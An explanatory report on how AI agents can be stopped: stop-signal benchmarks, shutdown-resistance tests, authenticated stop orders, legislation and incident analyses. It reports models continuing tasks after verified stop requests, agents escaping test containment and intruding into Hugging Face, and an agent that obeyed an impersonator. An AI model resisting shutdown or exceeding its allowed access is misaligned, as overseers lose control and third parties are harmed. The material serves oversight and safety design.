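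### Stop signals for other people's agents

A website owner can't revoke the credentials of a stranger's agent or end its process, but can put text on a page that the agent will read. This works only if the model acts on the text. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to measure whether such text can stop an agent in the middle of a harmful task.

The benchmark contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment, cybercrime and collecting personal data. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6, plus a version of Qwen3.5 without its safety training. Some agents also processed images, and operators had told some to ignore stop signals. Every agent that began its task encountered the stop signal on the second page it visited.

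Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of signal. Their main measure is how many agents stopped as soon as they saw the signal, excluding those that had refused before seeing it. The last column shows how often a GPT-5.2 agent completed ordinary, harmless tasks on pages with the same signal.

| Signal | Malicious agents stopped, average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
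| Text selected by an automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Machine-optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The highest stop rate was 98.1%, for an image-reading agent running on Grok-4.3. Averaged over the four signals, the rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. An attacker who expects a signal can make it much less effective by ordering the agent to ignore signals. After such an order, the text from the automated search stopped the agent 16.4% of the time, and the handwritten command 7.7%.

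The damage to harmless agents matters more on a website with many legitimate visitors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 visiting agents are malicious, and all of them behave like the GPT-5.2 agents in the tests. The text from the automated search would immediately stop about 50 of the malicious agents, but about 5,600 fewer legitimate tasks would succeed. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages and bulk downloads.

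In practice the success rates would probably be lower, since some agents would never load or process the part of the page containing the signal. The tests covered only web agents and ran each combination once. They measured whether an agent stopped, but not whether the harm would otherwise have occurred. A company has better ways to stop its own invoice agent, but it should expect that agent to encounter other people's signals. If a supplier's website displayed one, the agent might abandon a legitimate payment.

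### What tests of current models show

Thorstad reports that in laboratory tests Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026, three of thirteen leading models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that either clearer instructions about how to comply or an explanation of the reason for the shutdown eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

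*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models in ordinary programming work. Each test inserted a request to stop into the record of a task in progress to see what the model would do next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from the SWE-chat logs of real developers. The study used six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

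The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models could not check who had sent the request.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% |
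| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 23.0% |

Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was thirteen times its rate on SWE-bench, although both consist of software tasks, so a company should test an agent on the kind of work it will do. Models do apply what they have learned to new situations, as Thorstad says, but unevenly.

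Some of the non-compliance was reasonable caution, since an agent that obeyed every message would also obey an impostor. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. But caution doesn't explain all of it. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In some responses the model put the task first, and in others it argued that the task was nearly finished.

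The wording of the stop request also affected compliance. In the tests without a signature check, non-compliance was highest when the order to stop followed a warning that the agent had almost used up its budget (20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench). It was 0.9% and 3.1% when a human overseer called an emergency halt. Even with the check available, one model responded to the budget warning by hurrying to finish. A stop order should therefore identify who is giving it and avoid anything that resembles a deadline.

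Neither study measures how often deployed agents resist being stopped. Schlatter and colleagues used a single task, a list of mathematics problems, where continuing did no harm. Biyani and colleagues recorded the response to one request and blocked the commands that followed, so they did not test whether a model that agreed to stop would actually do so. Their models could not prevent a request from being sent, and they were pursuing goals from their instructions rather than unwanted goals acquired in training.

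Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 95% for SWE-bench, 98% for Terminal-Bench and 79% for SWE-chat. The same two models gave records of real use an average of 81%, so the SWE-chat figures may be the better guide to ordinary behaviour, though only in programming.

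An agent that doesn't comply may give no sign of it. In the tests without a signature check, the model continued its task without refusing or asking for a delay in 77% of the non-compliant responses. A monitor that looks for refusals would miss most of these cases. The company should cut off the invoice agent's payments at the gateway before asking the agent to stop, and end the process if it makes any further tool call.

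## Who may use the switch, and how the order is checked

In Biyani and colleagues' tests, some models refused to stop because the request looked suspicious. A company can check who gave a stop order, but the check takes time and will sometimes reject an authorized person. A switch can therefore fail by blocking a needed stop or by acting on a false order.

### False stops and refused stops

Perez recounts a false stop from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues. A stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator rights. It had judged his identity mainly by his name and tone.

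Only the first of those actions is a stop. Deleting the files destroys evidence, and transferring the rights gives the impostor control. A channel for stop orders should therefore carry no other commands, so that a forged order can cause at most an interruption.

The malware found at the Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, later named Triton, could have caused both errors. A safety controller that it had reprogrammed might ignore a real emergency, and the accidental shutdown that exposed the malware was a false stop. Checking the sender of each order does not protect against an attacker who can rewrite the device that does the checking. For the invoice agent, the right to use the switch and the right to change the gateway's software should therefore belong to different people.

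Operators of machines in public places usually accept some false stops in exchange for a fast response. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. Boston's authority ran a campaign about the buttons after the death in Somerville. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone pressed the button within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in the earlier accident. The quick stop helped rescue the rider, but one case doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

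False alarms also cause disruption. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways fine people for false alarms, but fines deter only people who expect to be caught. A software switch can at least record who used it.

### Checking that an order is genuine

A stop order for the invoice agent could work as follows:

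1. Sign: an employee's device writes an order that names the agent, the action, the time and a serial number. It adds a digital signature, a code that only her secret key can produce.
2. Verify: the gateway checks the signature against its list of employees' keys.
3. Authorise: the gateway checks that this employee may give this order to this agent.
4. Reject copies: the gateway refuses an order that is too old or reuses a serial number.
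5. Act and reply: the gateway carries out the order and confirms that it has done so.

The third step is necessary because a signature proves who sent an order but not that the sender was allowed to give it. The fourth matters most for restarts. Without it, an attacker who had copied Monday's restart order could send it again during Tuesday's emergency.

Designers can easily forget to include a reply to the person who gives the stop order. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An operator who gets no reply may also try something more drastic, such as cutting the server's power, which would destroy evidence held in memory.

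All five steps take place outside the agent, which, as Perez argues, should not be able to judge whether a valid command binds it.

Software can check a signature in far less than a second. Most of the delay comes from the employee, who has to find her device and log in. A two-minute login lets through €2,400 in a real emergency. In the earlier example, a needless full stop cost €2,000 and needlessly narrowing the agent's permissions cost €100. If the login blocks every false order, it pays for itself when the number of false orders per real emergency exceeds:

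- For a full stop: 2,400 ÷ 2,000 = 1.2
- For narrowing: 2,400 ÷ 100 = 24

Few companies would face 24 false orders for every real emergency, so narrowing should need only a light check. The employee on duty could log in at the start of her shift and then confirm each order by touching a security key. If the touch takes five seconds, the delay costs about €100. A colleague could misuse her desk while she was away, but could do little harm if the desk allowed only narrowing.

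The login system may fail during an emergency. The company then has to telephone the bank, and the bank has to check that the caller is genuine. They can agree in advance on a list of authorized callers and a number for the bank to call back. Without such an agreement, an impostor might halt the company's payments, or the bank might refuse a genuine request.

### Separate rights to restrict, stop and restart

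The person who notices a danger often lacks the authority to stop the machine. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California addressed this by allowing any refinery employee to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. Passenger alarms on current British trains divide authority in a similar way. The alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

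The invoice agent's switch could divide the rights according to the harm that a false order would do:

| Order | Who may give it | Harm from a false order |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "pay" and "edit" | Any finance employee, or the monitor | About €100 |
| Full stop | The operator on duty | About €2,000 |
| Restore permissions after an automatic alarm | A named employee who has investigated it | Fraud may resume at €1,200 a minute |
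| Restart after a full stop | Two people | The same, with all sub-agents active again |
| Delete the agent's records | Nobody until the investigation ends | Lost evidence |

Restarting the agent needs the strictest check, because someone using it to steal would gain from a false order to restart it but not from a false order to stop it. A manager with many overdue invoices also has a reason to restart too early, and shouldn't make that decision alone. The delay from checking is acceptable because late payments are usually easier to fix than stolen ones.

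Separate rights also limit what a thief can do with one employee's credentials. They don't help if the company gives them all to one administrator for convenience. A small firm may not have enough staff to divide them, but it could ask its bank or an outside accountant to approve restarts.

### Approval by two people

Requiring two people makes a false order harder to give, but a needed order may fail because one of them is asleep. Suppose each authorised person has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, and an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any one person's account. If these chances are independent, the results are:

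| Approval rule | Needed order approved within five minutes | Attacker can give a false order |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 90% | 1% |
| Any one of four people | 99.99% | 3.9% |
| Two named people | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of four people | 99.6% | 0.06% |

Requiring any two of four authorized people to approve an order protects better against both false orders and unavailable staff than relying on one named person. In practice, these failures are not fully independent. One deceptive email may compromise several accounts, and a network fault may make everyone unreachable. A junior employee may also approve whatever her manager has already signed, so the second person should see the evidence as well as the first person's request.

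If the second approval takes three minutes and the agent keeps paying, nine more payments go out, totaling €3,600. The company can avoid this by letting one person remove "pay" and "edit" immediately and requiring the second approval only for later steps. It could also let the operator order a full stop without prior approval, but require a colleague to confirm it within 15 minutes. If nobody confirms, the agent should return to reading and drafting, without the power to pay.

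### Logs that reveal tampering

After an emergency, the company needs to know who gave each order and what the agent did. An attacker or an embarrassed employee may want to change that record. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible by linking the entries. For each entry rₙ, the software calculates a short fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is a hash function, a calculation whose result, called a fingerprint, changes unpredictably if anyone alters the input. Changing an old entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor. If it sends one every minute, an attacker can secretly rewrite at most the last minute of the log, or about 60 tool calls.

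The calculation adds almost no delay, so the log can cover every order and tool call. It doesn't prevent a false order or correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it. It mainly helps with the restart decision and discourages insiders, who can no longer expect to erase what they did.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A genuine order can be impossible to carry out precisely. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Fable 5 had been public for three days, while only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An Axios headline cited by Perez gave the company's deadline as 90 minutes.

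The government cited national security and pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. It disclosed no specific national-security finding and has not published the directive. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

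Access returned in stages after the government validated the classifier that Anthropic trained to block the bypass. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic could have separated out foreign users only if it had reliable records of nationality before the order arrived. Collecting them from everyone would have been intrusive, and users could have lied unless Anthropic checked documents. An order aimed at the bypass would have matched the stated concern more closely, but Anthropic's safeguards could not yet recognise the bypass, as such an order would have required. Until the new classifier was ready, withdrawing Fable 5 may have been the only certain way to block the bypass. That argument supports a temporary withdrawal from everyone, but not an order based on nationality.

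A company can prepare by considering which partial stops it might lawfully be ordered to make. For example, a court might freeze payments to one of the company's suppliers. If the gateway can only switch "pay" on or off, the company has to stop paying every supplier to obey the order. A list of blocked suppliers would let it keep paying the others.

### Shutdown rules in Europe and California

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14(4)(e) will require providers to build in a stop button or similar procedure that lets a human overseer halt the system "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define. The organisation using the system must suspend use when it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, but public authorities have no power to operate the stop button.

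The European Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Responsibility under the Act can also move to a company that is less able to carry out a stop. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider, even though the original developer may still run the underlying model. The new provider therefore needs a contract that obliges the developer to help with a stop, because the cooperation the Act requires between them is mainly about showing that the system complies.

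California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" covering training, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances.

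### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill's text, dated 13 July, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company with the invoice agent would be exempt, but its model provider might not be.

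The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Covered companies would then have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending a pattern of use is the kind of finer control that was missing in June, but a company can use it only if it can recognise the pattern.

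The government could order action only after the Secretary of Homeland Security, having consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determined that a covered incident had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
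- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Perez criticises the bill for responding to completed incidents instead of imminent harm. That is fair for the second kind of incident, which requires damage. At its normal rate, the invoice agent would need about eight weeks to pay out €100 million. The other three kinds require no damage, so the government could act on them before anyone is hurt. The fourth is so broad that, read literally, it could include an agent that tidies a folder without being asked. The main limit is that the government's order must be proportionate to the incident.

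*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes powers to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. The bill lists throttling and disabling a single capability only among the measures the department must consider requiring, not among the four abilities every covered company must have. The government could probably still order a slowdown, because the bill's list of possible orders is open-ended. But a company that had never built a way to slow its system might have to suspend it instead, as Anthropic did when it could not separate its users.

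A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this independently. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The text sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for resuming service.

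The bill does not cover incidents during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the July intrusion at Hugging Face began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have covered the event that drew attention to it. On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

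| | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required ability | Interrupt the system and halt it in a safe state | Shut down training, the model and its derivatives | Stop output, end or suspend access, shut down |
| Who decides on a stop | The human overseer | The developer, under conditions stated in advance | The company, or the government after a covered incident |
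| Status in late November 2026 | Enacted | Vetoed in 2024 | In committee |

A second federal bill, the Frontier Act, would let the government intervene earlier, during development and before a disaster. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would complement the first, which mainly concerns systems already in use. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the Frontier Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

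Some states are using their purchasing to set safeguards for AI. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that on 23 September Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. A purchasing rule can take effect without a new law, but it covers only the systems the state buys.

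### Forty instruments, seven binding requirements

Of the forty governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding stopping requirements:

| Instrument | What it can stop |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system in use, or the sale of a system or model |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system or service, at a government agency's request, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
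| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | A system involved in a serious incident |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Illegal content, or a service whose provider refuses to correct it |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | A service that faces a major security threat |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A customer's licence, if the customer removes the system's ability to label its output |

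Only the first three provide a way to stop a running AI system. The others stop a service or someone's use of it. Under the California law, for example, the system can keep running for every other customer. None of the forty covers the servers an agent runs on, their chips or their power supply.

The proportion depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the 40 are US state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem. Counting them as one would make the result seven of 28. The 40 also include voluntary standards and company policies, and exclude laws on particular activities, such as driving, that may contain their own stopping powers. The gaps in the seven binding instruments are therefore stronger evidence than the proportion.

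The company policies matter because developers can usually stop their own models faster than a regulator can. According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying development or withholding a release, but not halting a model that is already running. Their staff may well have unpublished procedures for this, but outsiders can't hold the companies to them.

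### The case for public shutdown powers

A company that earns money from an AI system has a reason to keep it running, and usually holds most of the evidence about the danger. Among the surveyed laws that set a threshold for stopping a system, most let the company decide whether that threshold has been reached. A public authority can consider the interests of people outside the company, including those who never chose to use the system.

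A public authority can also direct several companies at once. After the Conficker computer worm began to spread in November 2008, software companies and internet registries formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant later said the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would leave if it tried. Stopping an agent may likewise require its owner, a cloud provider and a model provider to act together.

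Aviation shows how such a power can work. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes and before investigators had established the cause. Its order allowed for a safe state by letting aircraft already in the air land first. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020 on the condition that each aircraft receive specified repairs before flying again. But the FAA could draw on regulators' decades of knowledge about aircraft, whereas AI regulators still depend heavily on developers' own tests.

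### The case against them

A government could use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes or a service that carries criticism of it. Secrecy makes this harder to detect. In the Fable 5 case, neither the public nor independent experts could assess the national-security finding because the government had not disclosed it. A general power to stop AI systems would make such orders easier to give, although a statute could require the government to give reasons that a court can review.

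A mistaken order can do damage that outlasts it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the government issued another with the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the moratorium eliminated roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, and reports that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

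Officials may also misunderstand what depends on a running system. In July 2013, firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, following the railway's instructions. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes, and once it was off, the pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. An authority ordering a shutdown needs someone on hand who knows what the system keeps running or holds safe.

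False confidence in the switch is a less visible danger. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the AI Kill Switch Act would still depend on private companies cooperating, and that some people fear future models could bypass a switch. An order to a developer also can't reach copies of a model that others already have. Lieu and another congressman, Brett Guthrie, support a kill switch but reject a slowdown in AI development, according to MeriTalk. A switch that fails will do more harm if lawmakers have relied on it instead of taking earlier precautions.

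Perez proposes an emergency power with limits that meet some of these objections. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons, limit disruption to other users and state the conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. The affected companies could obtain a prompt review. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without the AI system. An order's expiry must not restart the system automatically. The decision should return to the operator, who still has to show that the fault is gone.

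## What real incidents and tests show

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. Its May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a classification scheme, then applied it to the other 1,400.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. Perez then resolved the differences between their classifications and removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

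| Question | Same answer from both models | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was the AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system, if anything? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Was a stop feasible, and what was missing? | 60% | 0.32 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the share of identical answers and c the share that chance alone would produce, then:

κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

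For the question of what stopped the system, these figures put chance agreement, c, at about 0.63, so the models achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Perez notes that kappa is a harsh measure when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. The 0.32 for feasibility is still weak, so the findings about what was missing deserve less confidence than the count of stops.

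Perez fixed the questions before the models began. Perez used a preview of 200 incidents to help set the rules for settling disagreements, and fixed those rules before applying them to the full set. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models agreed and changed the answers for five, so two models can agree and both be wrong.

### Who stopped the systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from these sources:

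| Source of the stop | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| Order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| Court order | 41 | 17% |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| Technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The technical cut-off that most people mean by "kill switch" was the least common kind of stop. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

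It isn't always clear what counts as a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop, because its rules exclude a withdrawal after the harm is complete. Yet it counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, even though that came after a car had killed a pedestrian. Perez says that classifying the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

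### What was missing

The study classed none of the harms as impossible to stop. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. Of these, 506 lacked someone with the authority to order or carry out the stop, and 126 lacked the technology.

| Type of harm or system | Lacked authority | Lacked technology | Share that lacked authority |
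|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that isn't agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is an example of missing authority. Courts could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the technology to intervene was missing. The car drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky, and no system then existed that would have recognised the danger.

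The result for informational harms depends heavily on how Perez classed deepfakes and similar material on online platforms. Perez attributed these cases to a lack of authority because there was no legal duty to remove the material and no cross-border remedy. Reliable screening before publication isn't technically feasible either, so another researcher could reasonably class many of these cases as technical.

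Perez hadn't planned the breakdown by harm and autonomy in advance, and its agentic group is small. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology for a stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents. Still, the pattern fits the invoice agent. The company has full authority over its own agent, so if it can't stop the agent, the more likely reason is that it lacks a gateway or a complete list of sub-agents.

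### Why more autonomous systems were stopped more often

Of the systems that weren't agentic, 18% were stopped, compared with 23% of those that assisted a human decision and 32% of the agentic ones. The odds of a stop were about 2.2 times as high for agentic systems as for those that weren't agentic. When Perez compared systems that had caused the same type of harm, the ratio rose to about 3.1. The simple comparison understated the difference because two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, and systems that caused physical harm were stopped less often than others at the same level of autonomy.

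These figures don't show that autonomy makes a system easier to stop. Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that the machines may pose greater risks, and says the evidence is insufficient to tell which explanation is right. The operators of autonomous systems may also be easier to find. A robotaxi company has a known owner and a permit that an agency can suspend, whereas anyone with a common tool can make a fake video. The models also agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about what stopped it.

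Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved shutdown resistance. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting a political topic into unrelated answers, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed.

### Successful stops that nobody reports

A database of harms tends to miss the stops that worked best. Suppose 1,000 AI systems begin to cause harm and their operators stop half of them early. If half of the unstopped cases are recorded but only 5% of the stopped ones are, the database will contain 250 unstopped cases and 25 stopped ones. The stopping rate calculated from it will be 9%, although the true rate is 50%.

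The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, so it captures some successes, but it doesn't label them consistently. It also favours recent and highly visible incidents, with a median date in 2024. The 80% figure therefore describes reported harms, and a company can't use it to estimate how likely its own switch is to fail.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Most of this timeline comes from a technical report that OpenAI published the following month.

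| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about the agents, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alarm, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The tests resume under new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
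| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alarm about agents in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and begins containing them |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the model family mainly responsible has been shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from that family, which it has since found still running |

Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI identified the source four days after the disclosure and nine days after the intrusion began. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

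Hugging Face replaced credentials without needing to know the source, but this protected only Hugging Face. The agents kept running at OpenAI, and on 19 July they were still gaining access to more of its internal systems. Once OpenAI acted, it took three days to report that the model family was shut down and another six to deal with the version it had missed. An incomplete list of running copies can delay a full stop even when a company owns both the model and the computers.

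On 27 June, the responders had traced the alarm to the right test but let the test continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on a series of warnings during this period. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how much the agents were communicating with each other.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI narrowed the agents' access by removing a shared credential from new work and limiting the requests that agents could make to the internal service. The agents reached the internet by another route on 8 July, the day after testing resumed. The restrictions addressed the weakness OpenAI had found, but the agents still had access to a service with other weaknesses. When staff don't know how an agent exceeded its limits, they should remove every connection it doesn't need and keep the test stopped until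 they understand what happened.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report describes tighter limits on outgoing connections, isolated virtual machines for high-risk work, and two separate layers of network control. The company also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false.

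The June test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, but under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause. The time limits suit research better than payments, however, because the invoice agent would pay out €72,000 if both 30-minute periods ran out.

When the report appeared, OpenAI was still developing a tool to find and halt tests by workload, type of agent or task, and a mechanism to end a test if paged staff don't answer. It was also still defining who may pause activity or approve a restart. The company says its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the intrusion, but it improved that monitoring knowing what had happened.

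OpenAI also commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the intrusion but not the days when OpenAI stopped its agents, so the account of the stop comes mainly from the company.

### An automatic stop that failed

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first successfully contacted an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

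The episode lasted about 162 minutes, including 12 minutes for detection. Over the full episode, the invoice agent would make 486 payments worth €194,400. If the automatic stop had worked when the alert came, the total would have been 36 payments worth €14,400. Faster detection would have saved relatively little, because almost all the delay came afterwards.

Operators also need a way to check that an automatic stop has worked. For the invoice agent, a separate program could look for new tool calls one minute after every stop order. If it found any, it would cut the agent's network connection and page a second employee. This check should use different software and credentials from the original stop, because otherwise one fault could disable both.

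OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after the incident. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorised internet access the company had reported since announcing its new controls in August. OpenAI said it would resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run further adversarial tests.

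### A user who could not stop her agent

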